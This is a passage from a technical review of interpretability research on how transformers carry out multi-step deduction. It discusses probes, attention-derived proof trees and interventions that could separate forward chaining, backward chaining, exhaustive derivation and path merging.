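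This shows that the copied state affects the answer, but not that it contains only the current node, since a state that already held information about the end of the walk would pass the same test. In another test, states were copied from a prompt with a different ring. A network that stores only its current position should then continue from there along the new ring, but this happened in only one of five runs, and in none for the two-layer block. For most runs, it is therefore uncertain whether each iteration applies the next edge to a stored position.

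### What a depth curve can show

A plot of accuracy against the number of layers is most informative when a network succeeds with fewer layers than the proof has steps, because the network must then be combining steps or using a shortcut. Testing it on problems sampled differently can help show which. Researchers also have to keep width fixed, or they may mistake the effect of a wider network for that of a better procedure.

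Failure is harder to interpret, because it can come from the training rather than from too few layers. Xu and colleagues' eight-layer network learned branches of only three edges from answers alone, but handled six after a different training schedule. The ordinary 32-layer network on the ring succeeded or failed depending on its learning rate. In both cases, a curve drawn from the failed runs would have wrongly suggested that the task needed more layers.

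Extra layers also make the evidence harder to interpret. A six-layer network doesn't have to double its reach at each layer to handle proofs only five links long, and Saparov and colleagues found that many merges in their networks were smaller than they could have been. The layer at which a fact becomes readable may therefore show only how the network happened to spread the computation across its layers. A better measure is the smallest number of layers that succeeds at each proof length, tested with several training runs at each depth and more than one learning rate.

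Even if careful measurements show that each extra link in a proof requires one more layer, the network could be using either backward chaining or exhaustive derivation. The two differ in whether the network also derives facts that aren't on the path to the conclusion.

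## Whether facts the question does not need are also derived

In the worked example, a network that chains backwards from E never derives the off-path facts F and G, while one that derives everything reaches both. With a causal mask, whether a network derives such unneeded facts depends partly on where the question appears in the prompt.

### What can happen before the question arrives

When the question comes last, a causal mask prevents it from affecting the network's states at the facts and rules. The network therefore derives any conclusions at those tokens without information about which ones the question needs. It can start to select conclusions relevant to the question only at the question's own tokens.

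This argument doesn't show that the network derives anything before the question. An *eager* network would derive consequences while it reads the rules, whereas a *deferred* one would store the rules and derive consequences only after the question gives a goal. Brinkmann and colleagues' register tokens are one intermediate case, since they trace partial paths from a few nodes before the network has any information about the goal.

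*Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (2026) makes practical use of the same property. The method appends several questions to one shared text and masks each question from the others. All the questions then use the same set of states for the text.

The constraint can also hurt accuracy. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions about a passage. If the answer options come before the passage, the options' states contain no information about the passage, so the network has to compare the two at the very end. A measure of how much the answer drew on the passage was 0.335 in this order and 0.797 when the passage came first. Models without a causal mask were almost equally accurate in both orders.

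If the question comes first, or the attention mask is bidirectional, the rule tokens can receive information from the question. The network can then ignore F and G, but it does not have to. Saparov and colleagues used networks without a causal mask, and they still hypothesize that the networks compute, for every vertex, the set of vertices reachable from it.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) suggests that, in models that answer questions about images, the order of the question and image changes how information flows. Blocking the answer position from attending directly to the question reduced accuracy from 0.588 to 0.532 when the question came after the image. When the question came first, the block had no effect, and the answer position drew on the image instead. The image's states may already have absorbed the question, but the question's content could also have reached the answer through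 the tokens in between. The task also involved looking things up in an image rather than deduction.

### Arithmetic problems with spare quantities

The best-known evidence that a transformer works out more than it needs comes from Ye and colleagues, who generated arithmetic word problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. Each sentence defines one quantity in terms of up to four others or a given number. For example, the number of daypacks in each film studio might be 12 more than the sum of two other quantities. The network must also work out some totals that no sentence states, such as all the backpacks in a school. The sentences come in random order, and the arithmetic is modulo 23 to keep the numbers small.

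A quantity with several inputs is like a rule with several premises, since the network can compute it only after it has all the inputs. A problem may contain quantities that the question doesn't need. The written solutions used for training compute only the needed ones, each after its inputs.

Ye and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks, most with 12 layers, on these problems from scratch. They put the question at the end of the problem for some networks and at the beginning for others. In the harder of their two collections, the training solutions had at most 21 arithmetic operations, and no test problem shared its solution template with a training problem. With the question at the end, the 12-layer network solved 99.5% of problems with 21 operations and 84.3% of those with 32, where a problem counted as solved only if every written step was correct.

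The solutions written by Ye and colleagues' networks also contained almost no unneeded steps. Suppose a problem says that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y. The solution needs X but not E, even though E can be computed as soon as X is known. Correct solutions contained on average 0.00 unneeded quantities, even on problems longer than any in training. When the researchers replaced the question with one about a randomly chosen quantity, which changes the kind of problem considerably, the average rose but stayed below 0.5 per solution.

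The network must therefore determine which quantities it needs before it writes about them. But this result covers only the text the network writes, and the training solutions never included an unneeded step. The network could still compute E internally without writing it down.

### Six probes, and two orders of the prompt

To find out what the network computes internally, Ye and colleagues trained probes for six properties:

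- whether the answer requires quantity A;
- whether A depends on quantity B, directly or through other quantities;
- whether the solution so far has computed A;
- the value of A, with a separate label for "not yet computed";
- whether the next sentence of the solution could compute A, because all its inputs are available;
- whether A is both required and ready to compute.

A standard probe has a fixed set of possible outputs, but these problems draw on roughly 100,000 possible names for quantities, so the researchers gave the probe the names as input. They cut off the text at the point of interest and appended a description of A, or of A and B, between two marker tokens. They then ran the frozen network on the extended text and applied a linear classifier to the last layer's state at the closing marker. Along with the classifier, they trained a small adjustment to the network's input embeddings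 to help the network handle the unfamiliar format. For the dependency probe, they cut off the text at the end of the problem, which comes before the question in problem-first prompts.

The table gives results for the networks trained on the harder collection, tested on problems with 32 operations:

| What was measured | Problem first | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: A depends on B (A unneeded, correct answer "yes") | 99.2% | 98.8% |
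| Probe: A depends on B (A unneeded, correct answer "no") | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Probe: A is ready to compute (A unneeded, "yes") | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Probe: A is ready to compute (A unneeded, "no") | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Probe: the answer requires A | 95.5% | 99.3% |
| Probe: the answer requires A, after a change of question | 92.0% | 97.2% |
| Whole written solution correct | 84.3% | 84.5% |

Most pairs of quantities are unrelated, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right about 83% of the time on dependency. The separate accuracies for "yes" and "no" show that the actual probe does much better. As a second baseline, the researchers ran the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. They report that the trained network's accuracies are high compared with both baselines, except on the hardest problems. The classifier and the embedding adjustment alone therefore can't explain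 the results.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the network works out all the dependencies before it receives a question, a skill they say it doesn't need to fit the training data. They contrast this with people, who tend to reason backwards from the question and overlook facts the question doesn't need.

### Dependency is not derivation

Even on the most generous reading, the dependency probe doesn't show that the network derives off-path facts. Knowing that Z depends on E means knowing that a route leads from E to Z. In the worked example, this corresponds to the link from H to I, which path merging records although neither statement is true. Deriving a fact would correspond to computing that E equals 8.

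The value probe can't show whether the network also derives quantities the question doesn't need. The probe's label for a quantity is its number if the solution has already computed it, and "not yet computed" otherwise. Correct solutions leave out unneeded quantities, so the label for those quantities is always "not yet computed". The probe would score no higher on a network that had internally computed that E is 8.

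The readiness probe comes closer. An unneeded quantity is ready when all its inputs have values, just as F is one step away once A is true. The probe is 97% to 99% accurate in the table, so the network evidently represents which unneeded quantities it could compute next. Exhaustive derivation needs this information to choose its next round, but the probe doesn't show that the network carries out the round.

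The design of the probe suggests a more basic problem with the dependency result, which is that the network may work out a dependency only when probed. A depends on B exactly when a question about A would require B, and training on written solutions taught the network to work that out. Once the names of A and B appear at the end of the text, the frozen network can use all its layers to trace the dependency. The embedding adjustment may help the marker tokens act as a question. High accuracy therefore shows that the network can find any dependency when prompted, but not that it had stored the dependency beforehand.

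The probe may prompt the network to work out the dependencies it tests. The random-weight baseline doesn't exclude this, because a random network can't trace dependencies when prompted either. The question-first results also leave it open. A network that already has the question can ignore unneeded quantities while it reads the problem, which might have made some of their dependencies harder to recover, but the probe recovered them about as well as when the question came last. This would happen whether the network works out every dependency regardless of the question or works out the tested ones when the probe prompts it.

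The score of the probe for required quantities did depend on the order. It was 99.3% with the question first and 95.5% with the problem first, and the gap was slightly larger after a change of question. If a network had stored every dependency by the end of the problem, it could look up the required quantities, and a late question should make little difference. The gap is only weak evidence against complete storage, because the network may have stored the dependencies and still made mistakes in looking them up.

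Ye and colleagues also measured this probe's accuracy across the layers of a 20-layer network. In early layers the probe was accurate mainly for quantities close to the question, and in later layers for quantities up to eight steps away. They interpret this as the network searching back from the question layer by layer. But an eager network would also need more layers to work out longer dependencies while reading the problem, so it could produce the same pattern.

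Another advantage of the probe for required quantities is that its errors match the network's behaviour. When the network wrote out an unneeded quantity, the probe correctly labelled it as unneeded in only 17% to 49% of cases, so whatever the probe reads is closely tied to what the network writes. There is no such link for dependencies between unneeded quantities, since the solutions almost never mention them.

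### Networks that wait for the question

Several studies suggest that pretrained language models defer computation. The most direct is *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which models read short stories about seven numbered boxes. Each story lists what the boxes contain, then gives operations such as putting a watch into Box 1 or moving an apple from Box 0 to Box 1. It ends with an unfinished sentence about the contents of one box. The contents of the other six boxes are the off-path facts.

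One set of probes, trained on CodeLlama-13B's state at the last token, predicted whether each object was in the box that the story asked about. Its accuracy was nearly 90%, where guessing gives 50%. A second set, trained on the same state, predicted which box each object was in, and its accuracy stayed below 30%, against about 12% for guessing. Both figures count only objects that the story mentions. A third set could identify which objects the story had mentioned, so the network had kept the objects but not sorted them by box. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

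The network might have computed the contents of other boxes and stored them at earlier tokens. Tang and colleagues tested this by probing the box number in each operation for the contents of that box so far. In CodeLlama-13B, the probe found 29% of the objects actually in the box, and only 13% of the objects it named were correct. At the last token of the story, the figures for the queried box were 63% and 57%. However, they probed the earlier tokens only after the last layer. Later tokens can't read a state at that depth, because each layer's attention uses the output of the layer before. Anything the network had stored for later use would have to be present in an earlier layer, so this test could have missed it.

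The network's mistakes are better evidence. When a story removes an object from a box, the network attaches a kind of "removed" tag to the object's token, which later lowers the object's score. When the researchers erased the tag, the object reappeared in the answer. Because the tag isn't tied to a box, they predicted that an instruction to remove the hat from Box 0 would make the network leave it out of Box 3, where it actually was. CodeLlama-13B made this mistake in 84% of such stories, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. The mistake would be expected if a network recorded each operation and combined the records when asked, but not if it kept an up-to-date list for every box.

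These models did poorly on the task, which limits what we can infer from them. With the prompt format used for the probes, CodeLlama-13B gave the exact contents of a non-empty box 12.6% of the time after one operation on it. Llama-3.1-70B scored 28.8%, with empty boxes included. A better model might track every box. The task also differs from deduction because a later operation can make an earlier fact false, whereas a fact derived from Horn rules stays true.

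Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested whether a network needs early computation at all. Llama-3-8B answers sums such as 42 + 20 + 15 directly with 99.4% accuracy. It could add the first two numbers while reading and then add the third. To find out, they restricted the network in three stages:

1. For nearly half of the layers, they replaced each token's state with its average over many other sums that had the same token in that position. Each token could still register what number it was and what kind of problem it belonged to, but nothing about the other numbers in this particular sum.
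2. For the next two layers, only the last token could read from the others.
3. For the remaining layers, the last token worked alone, apart from access to the first token of the prompt, which the network relies on for other reasons.

The restricted network still gave the right answer to 99.5% of the sums that the intact one had solved. No earlier token in the restricted network could have added the first two numbers, so the network doesn't need that intermediate result in advance. The intact network may still compute it, as a spare copy or for no purpose. Addition is also easy to leave until the last token, which can combine three numbers without applying a chain of rules. In a related test on two-step sums, *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) re-examined earlier work by Kudo and colleagues and found no evidence that the intermediate value was present before the written steps.

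*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) trains a three-layer transformer on prompts that contain two separate two-step chains, with a question about only one of them. The transformer first learned to guess between the ends of the two chains. Later in training, it switched abruptly to a "sequential query" procedure, which looks up one link and then the next. This procedure starts from the question, so it doesn't require the network to derive the end of the other chain.

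### Why training might reward early work

Under a causal mask, the states at the facts and rules contribute to the answer only through later tokens. Work on next-token prediction distinguishes two reasons why those states might be useful later. In *pre-caching*, a network computes information at one token that is useful only at later tokens. In *breadcrumbs*, the information that helps predict the next token also happens to help with later ones.

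*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) compared pre-caching and breadcrumbs by training networks "myopically", so that an error at a later token couldn't adjust the computation at earlier ones. A network that depends on pre-caching should lose accuracy under this restriction. Small models of about GPT-2's size showed little sign of pre-caching in ordinary text, but it mattered more in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), which studied Gemma 2, favours breadcrumbs. It used linear maps trained to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the network's states, and these maps relied more on features that help predict the next token than on pre-cached ones.

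Networks seem to prepare more for path-finding than for ordinary text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed a network's computation before its first output into a short code, then measured how much information the code contained about each later output. On text from an artificial grammar, the code contained information mostly about the next few tokens. On longer path-finding problems, it also contained information about tokens further along. But those later tokens are steps on the path the network was about to write, so this is evidence that it looks ahead to facts it needs.

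Together these studies suggest that whether a network derives facts early depends on whether doing so helps it predict its training text. If every later token might depend on any part of the current situation, it helps to keep all of it up to date. Tang and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues on a network trained on the board game Othello, whose states encoded the whole board. Nearly every square affects which moves are legal, so the network could use the whole board at each move. A deduction prompt usually ends with one question, so deriving F and G early helps only if the network has too few layers to derive them after the question, or if many training prompts ask about them.

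### Changing a fact, then asking about it

An intervention could show whether the network stored an off-path fact and draws on it. Add Z = E + 1 to the earlier problem, so that X is 5, E is 8, Y is 7 and Z is 9. Put the question last, and suppose that a researcher finds a state in the problem text that seems to record the value of E. The researcher changes this value to 10, leaves the equations alone, and then asks different questions after the same altered text:

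| Question | Network that stored E while reading | Network that works out E when asked |
|---|---|---|
| What is E? | 10 | 8 |
| What is Z? | 11 | 9 |
| What is Y? | 7 | 7 |

The question about Y is a control for whether the edit simply damaged the network. The question about Z needs E, and the question about Y doesn't. The edit is the same for all three questions, and when it is made, the network has no information about whether the question will need E. If the answers about E and Z change while the answer about Y doesn't, the network derived E before it had that information.

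Research on stored facts about people and places provides a precedent for this design. If a researcher changes the continent stored for a country, the model's answer about the country's continent should change, but not its answer about the country's language. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) builds this condition into the target of the intervention, using a switch that records whether the prompt asks about the edited variable. No published study appears to have applied the test to derived facts that the question doesn't need.

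Researchers would have to try the edit at each layer, because a new value for E can't change Z once the network has computed and stored it. The edit must also change only the value of E. A state borrowed from a prompt that says E = 5 + X might carry over the 5 as well as the 10, and the network could then recompute E from the altered equation. If no answer changes, the network may have kept a second copy of E elsewhere.

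In a simpler experiment, researchers could borrow the restriction that Mamidanna and colleagues used, letting each rule's tokens attend to one another but blocking attention between rules until the question appears. If accuracy on multi-step questions stayed the same, the network wouldn't need to derive anything early. If accuracy collapsed, the network would need to combine some rules before the question, and researchers could then use the edit to E to test whether it had stored actual values or only which quantities lead to which.

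To test whether a network becomes selective, deriving only the facts it needs, when the question comes first, the prompt would ask about Y, give the problem, and then ask an unexpected second question about Z. A selective network would not have stored E, so it would have to compute E from the equations, and editing any trace of E in the problem text should make no difference. The network would need some training on prompts with two questions, but the second question must stay unpredictable, or the training would favor deriving everything in advance.

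## What a proof tree recovered from attention shows

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, asked whether a model that answers correctly remembers the answer from its training text or works through the proof. They recovered parts of proof trees from the attention weights of GPT-2 and LLaMA, and concluded that these models often reason through several steps inside their layers. A tree in the attention weights is good evidence against pure recall but much weaker evidence about which procedure the model uses, because a network that derives everything, or one that merges paths, has to use the same statements as one that follows a single chain.

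### From millions of weights to a few hundred

Hou and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, GPT-2 had to name the *k*-th smallest of 16 numbers. The tree for this task has the *k* smallest numbers as its leaves and the answer as its root. They fine-tuned (trained further) a separate copy of GPT-2 for each *k* from 1 to 8. For the other two tasks, ProofWriter and ARC, they used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. ProofWriter is a successor to Clark and colleagues' puzzles and includes annotated proofs. ARC consists of multiple-choice questions from middle-school science exams, about 1,000 of which have annotated trees. LLaMA answered both with four worked examples in the prompt, and the researchers also fine-tuned a copy on ProofWriter.

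For a prompt of 100 tokens, LLaMA has millions of attention weights, far too many for a simple probe. Hou and colleagues reduced them as follows:

1. They kept only the attention paid by the last token, whose state yields the answer. For LLaMA, they took the largest value over all the tokens of the question instead.
2. They averaged over the heads in each layer.
3. For LLaMA, they also averaged over the tokens of each statement, which leaves one number per statement and layer.
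4. They removed the attention of layers that LLaMA could do without on the task. On ProofWriter this took out 13 of the 32 layers and cost about 2% in performance.

For a puzzle with 24 statements, this leaves 19 layers with 25 numbers each (one per statement and one for the question), or 475 in all.

The probe then answers two questions, which statements belong to the tree and at what height each of them stands:

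P(G | A) = P(V | A) · P(G | V, A)

Here A is the reduced attention, V the set of statements in the tree, and G the tree itself. The probe gets the correct set V before it predicts the heights. It is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by the labels of the most similar known cases and has no weights to train. The researchers chose it so that the probe itself could learn as little as possible about the task. They also ran it on a network with random weights and rescaled each result:

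score = (F1 − F1_random) / (1 − F1_random)

A score of 0 means the trained network's attention is no more informative than a random network's, and a score of 1 means the probe is always right.

### What the probe recovered

The table gives the scores multiplied by 100. The ProofWriter rows cover proofs that use a single rule.

| Model and task | Accuracy on the task | Which statements belong | Height of each |
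|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning, *k*-th smallest | 0% | 6–26 | below 1 to 21 |
| GPT-2 after fine-tuning | 91–99.6% | 77–94 | 88–98 |
| LLaMA, ProofWriter, 4 statements | 95% | 45 | 93 |
| LLaMA, ProofWriter, 24 statements | 86% | 9 | 80 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA, ProofWriter, 4 statements | 100% | 48 | 96 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA, ProofWriter, 24 statements | 100% | 17 | 94 |
| LLaMA, ARC, trees of depth 1 | 56% | 97 | 62 |

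Fine-tuning taught GPT-2 the task, and the tree became readable from its attention at the same time. On ProofWriter, the probe could place statements at the right height in the tree once it had the correct set, but it struggled to find that set among many unneeded statements. With 24 statements, the F1 score before rescaling was 57 for the fine-tuned LLaMA and 48 for the random network, even though the fine-tuned model answered every question correctly. The probe therefore did not recover the whole tree from attention on the larger puzzles. On ARC, it found the needed statements almost perfectly, but the model got only 56% of the answers right.

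Hou and colleagues also ran the probe on the attention of the first layer, then the first two, and so on. In GPT-2, the probe could identify the *k* smallest numbers from the early layers, but it could not pick out the answer among them until layer 10 of 12. In LLaMA, the score for finding the needed statements stopped rising at about layer 2, while the score for height kept rising into the middle layers. The researchers take this to mean that the model first selects the useful statements and then works out the reasoning steps.

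To test whether GPT-2 uses the information the probe reads, the researchers removed attention heads. Some heads attend to numbers of a particular rank, and others to particular positions in the list. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the 10% of heads most sensitive to rank, but changed little when they removed the 40% most sensitive to position. They infer that the model follows the tree, but any method of finding the *k*-th smallest number has to use the sizes of the numbers, so the result rules out very few other methods. They did not repeat the experiment on LLaMA.

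For LLaMA they relied on correlations, comparing accuracy with the probe's scores across 2,048 random groups of 64 to 128 ProofWriter puzzles. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with the height score and 0.27 with the score for finding the statements. Puzzle size might explain some of this, since accuracy and both probe scores fall as statements are added. But the two probe scores had practically no correlation with each other (0.0001), so size probably explains little. When they corrupted one unneeded statement per puzzle, accuracy fell by about 10% where the height score was below 0.7 and rose by about 4% where it was high.

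Hou and colleagues conclude that language models "may indeed be reasoning" step by step in this sense, and that they are more accurate and more robust when they do. Their correlations are evidence against shortcuts that ignore the content of the rules, since we would not expect such a shortcut to work better when the attention reflects the proof.

### Proofs of a single rule

Hou and colleagues kept only the ProofWriter puzzles with proofs of depth 0 or 1, about 70% of the data, so this evidence covers only very shallow trees. A proof of depth 1 consists of one rule at height 1 and the facts it needs at height 0, so finding a statement's height only requires telling facts from rules. In these puzzles a rule begins with "if" and a fact does not. A network whose attention treats the two kinds of sentence differently would score well on height without applying any rule. In puzzles with only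 two statements, the probe got every height right even on the random network.

The researchers explain in an appendix why they excluded the deeper proofs. In one puzzle, Erin is cold, the rules are that cold people are rough and rough people are white, and the question is whether Erin is white. The annotated proof goes from cold to rough to white. A model could also first combine the two rules into "cold people are white" and then apply the result to Erin. Both routes use the same three statements, and the researchers say they do not know which one the model takes.

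They describe path merging as the alternative. They restricted the data so that each puzzle would have one correct tree to score against. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed the ProofWriter puzzles on which stepwise chaining and path merging differ. A single rule application can't show whether a network chains several.

### The tree is a function of the prompt

Even if the probe had recovered deep trees perfectly, it would have recovered information already in the prompt, because the facts, rules and question together determine the proof.

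Write X for the prompt, G for its proof tree and Z for the network's internal states. A conventional program can compute the tree from the prompt, so G = g(X). The network computes its states from the same prompt, so Z = f(X). The information that the states carry about the tree is

I(G; Z) = H(G) − H(G | Z)

where H(G) measures the uncertainty about the tree and H(G | Z) the uncertainty that remains once one knows the states. Processing the prompt can't add information to it, and the prompt leaves no uncertainty about the tree, so

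I(G; Z) ≤ I(G; X) = H(G)

If different prompts always produce different states, we can in principle recover X from Z, and the two sides are equal. The states then determine the whole tree, regardless of how the network uses them or whether its weights are trained or random.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument about grammar in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They proved that BERT's states contain exactly as much information about a sentence's syntax as the sentence itself does, provided that no two sentences have the same states. They concluded that a perfect probe would teach researchers about language but nothing about the network.

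Hou and colleagues' result is still informative despite this argument. Their probe is far from perfect, but it did much better on trained networks than on random ones. It measures how easy the tree is to extract, which training can change. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a network may make information easier to extract, though they found this hard to define. Later work proposed ways to measure it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits the data available to the probe, and under its measure processing can add information. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measure only what the states offer beyond a baseline such as the identity of the word. A probe can miss much of what the states contain. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* reports that an ordinary probe at the last token failed to read even a digit that appeared in the question.

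The comparison with a random network therefore supports the modest claim that training arranged the attention so that parts of the tree are easy to read. Simple word matching could produce this pattern on one-rule proofs. The question "Is Erin white?" shares "Erin" with the fact about her and "white" with the rule used to conclude that she is white. A network that attends to statements sharing words with the question would pick out both, and could do so in its first layers, where the score for finding the statements levelled off.

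### Where the procedures coincide

In the worked example, the only proof of E starts from the fact A and applies the rules A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E. If any of these five statements is missing, E no longer follows, so every procedure that always answers correctly has to use all five. Finding all five in the attention therefore doesn't show which procedure the model uses. Hou and colleagues also removed the puzzles with more than one annotated proof, the only ones in which two correct procedures could rely on different premises.

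The order in which a network uses the statements might seem more informative. Leaving aside the layers it needs for reading the rules, the procedures would use them as follows:

| Procedure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward along one chain | A→B | B→C | C→D | D→E |
| Exhaustive derivation | A→B, A→F | B→C, F→G | C→D | D→E |
| Backward chaining | D→E | C→D | B→C | A→B |
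| Path merging | All pairs of rules that meet, such as A→B with B→C, and A→F with F→G | A⇒C with C⇒E, among others | – | – |
| Counting rules | All seven rules alike | – | – | – |

A forward chain and exhaustive derivation use each needed rule in the same round. The only difference is that exhaustive derivation also applies A→F and F→G. A probe that reads off the heights of the needed rules, layer by layer, would therefore find low rules before high ones in both cases. Hou and colleagues' height question can't distinguish the two even in principle, because it includes only statements in the tree, which leaves out A→F and F→G.

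The other question does include the unneeded statements. In a network that derives everything, A→F would look much like A→B, so the probe would have trouble telling which rule was needed. On ProofWriter, the probe did have trouble, and it did worse as the number of unneeded statements grew. This fits exhaustive derivation, but it also fits a network that selects the right statements at tokens the probe ignores, or in a few heads whose attention the averaging hides. The reported scores don't separate unneeded rules that apply from those that don't, so they can't show which explanation is right.

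The order in which a model's layers process the parts of a proof can help distinguish forward from backward procedures. Brinkmann and colleagues' network climbs from the goal towards the root, so its attention reaches the top of the proof first. In LLaMA, the probe identified the facts in the early layers and the rule in the middle ones. This order fits a forward procedure, but one fact and one rule are too few to establish a direction.

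Attention can also show no tree in a network that solves the task. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets of several types. Networks with at least 97% accuracy typically did not focus their attention on the last open bracket, although one would expect this from the textbook method, which keeps a list of the brackets still open. The researchers proved that a network can predict optimally as long as the contributions of each matched pair of brackets cancel out, which is possible even with attention spread evenly over all tokens. So the low scores for the fine-tuned LLaMA, which made no errors on ProofWriter, are not evidence that it failed to use the right statements.

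### Later probes for proof structure

In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) also used ProofWriter, but with the newer Qwen3 models, and they examined internal states instead of attention. They treated each proof as a graph whose points are its premises, intermediate conclusions and final answer. For each point, they gave the model the puzzle's facts and rules followed by that one statement, and averaged the states over the statement's tokens. They then used linear probes to predict each statement's depth in the proof, how far apart two statements are, and whether one directly supports the other, and rebuilt the graph from these predictions. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the probes worked best around layer 25.

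The probes did much better than three controls: the statement without the puzzle, a count of its words, and shuffled labels. The statement's wording therefore doesn't reveal its place in the proof, as the word "if" might in Hou and colleagues' data. But every statement in the test belongs to the proof, so the probes were never tested on facts outside it. The input, as the paper describes it, also leaves out the question, so the model's states can't show how it answers the question. Appending the statement may itself prompt the model to trace what supports it, as may also happen with Ye and colleagues' dependency probe.

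Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is "not purely sequential", while Hou and colleagues took the same kind of evidence as a sign of step-by-step reasoning. Neither conclusion follows from the recovered structure, because a proof step that needs two separate facts creates a branch in the tree whether the network establishes the facts one after the other or both at once.

Zhong and colleagues also adjusted the states towards the correct graph while a 4-billion-parameter model was writing out its reasoning. On puzzles the model had originally got wrong, the number of correct attempts rose from 47 to as many as 73 out of 363, and accuracy on the other puzzles hardly changed. So the states that the probes read influence the written reasoning. But the researchers computed the adjustment from the correct proof, so the gain doesn't show that the model would have built this graph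 itself to find the answer.

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked models to write the path between two nodes of a small binary tree, and probed the models' internal states at the nodes of the written path. The probes recovered both the depth of a node and the distance between two nodes much better than they did with shuffled nodes. Probes trained on trees of depth 1 and 2 still tracked distance in trees of depth 3 and 4, but tracked depth only weakly, with a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3. Removing the directions found by the probes reduced accuracy about as much as removing the same number of highest-variance directions. The reasoning models worked through the problem in text before they wrote the final path. The results therefore show that the models keep track of positions in the tree, but not how they found the path.

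Vompa and Tammet come closer to a test that could separate the procedures. At every token of the puzzle, they read whether the statement there is provable and compared the results with a logic program's output, so the correct labels include off-path facts. They rotated each layer's states to line up with the network's output space and read provability there, without training a probe. As they added layers, provability became easier to read across the whole puzzle, for problems of up to six rounds. They interpret this as a trace of forward chaining, with the proved statements stored across the prompt.

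This favours exhaustive derivation over a single chain, but the F1 score covers all statements together, so a network that marked the needed statements well and the off-path ones badly could still score fairly high. Training also pushed the networks toward exhaustive derivation. They learned to give direct answers alongside written derivations, and the program that wrote those derivations always took the first rule that applied, needed or not, until it reached the question. Vompa and Tammet add that a network need not learn a single algorithm.

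### Puzzles that would separate the procedures

A better test needs unneeded rules that resemble the needed ones in every respect except their role in the proof. The worked example could have three chains of equal length, with A as the only fact:

- A→B→C→D→E, which leads to the question
- A→F→G→J→K, which follows from A but is off the path
- H→I→L→M→N, which has no fact to start from

The second rule of each chain sits at the same depth, so any difference between them reflects the procedure. If E is the question, the procedures treat these rules differently:

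| Procedure | B→C | F→G | I→L |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain, forward or backward | Used | Not used | Not used |
| Exhaustive derivation | Used | Used in the same round | Not used |
| Path merging | Joined to its neighbours | Joined to its neighbours | Joined to its neighbours |

Asking about K instead of E swaps the roles of the first two chains without changing any fact or rule. If the difference between B→C and F→G then reverses, the network selects by relevance. If the difference stays the same, it comes from wording or position.

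Puzzles with two proofs provide a further test. Adding the rule G→D to the original example turns the off-path branch into a second four-rule proof of E. A network that follows one chain needs only one of the branches, while exhaustive derivation and path merging work through both. Backward chaining could use one or both, depending on whether attention goes to one of the two rules that conclude D or to both. A probe for such puzzles would have to accept either proof, just as Saparov and colleagues counted a step along any valid path as correct. Attention would still only suggest which branch matters. To confirm it, researchers would have to disable the state that records C and check whether the network can still reach E through G.

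## Telling a computed conclusion from a copied premise

Even on puzzles like these, a probe that decodes "C follows" from a network's states can mislead in two ways. The states may contain only copies of the premises, with the probe itself computing the conclusion from them. Or the states may contain the conclusion where no later part of the network uses it. Several controls help distinguish these cases from a conclusion that the network derives and then uses.

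### Information the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed that networks encode properties useless for their task. They trained pre-transformer networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on equally many ordinary sentence pairs and 50% for guessing. In another experiment they inserted the letter "c", which was irrelevant to the task, at random into half of the training strings. The network's states still encoded whether a string contained it.

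Hou and colleagues and Ye and colleagues compared trained networks with networks that had random weights. This control can rule out that the probe and the architecture alone produced the result. But training also teaches a network to copy words into a form that a probe can read easily, so a higher score for the trained network doesn't show whether it learned to derive the conclusion or only to copy the premises into that form.

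Ravichander and colleagues object that random networks also don't isolate what the training task contributed. Their networks started from word representations trained earlier on other text. When they replaced these with random ones, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82% to 61%, so much of the information had come from the earlier training.

A closer control is a second trained network that receives the same prompts but can solve its task without the value. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, a preprint dated November 2026 by the independent researcher Aur Shalev Merin, uses such a control. Five small transformers learned to add or subtract two numbers modulo 23, look up the result in a fixed table and add a third number. They never wrote out the first result, but before the third number appeared, a probe could read it with 90% to 100% accuracy in four networks and about 64% in the fifth.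 In control networks whose answers did not depend on that result, the probe did no better than on random functions of the two numbers. Whether the task required the value mattered here but not in the experiment on tense, perhaps because tense is visible in the verb, whereas a sum has to be computed.

### A digit that an ordinary probe cannot find

Studies of hidden reasoning often probe the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins. They take a successful probe as evidence that the network computed a value, and a failed one as evidence that it did not. Merin checked the inference from failed probes on a digit that appears in the question and so needs no computation.

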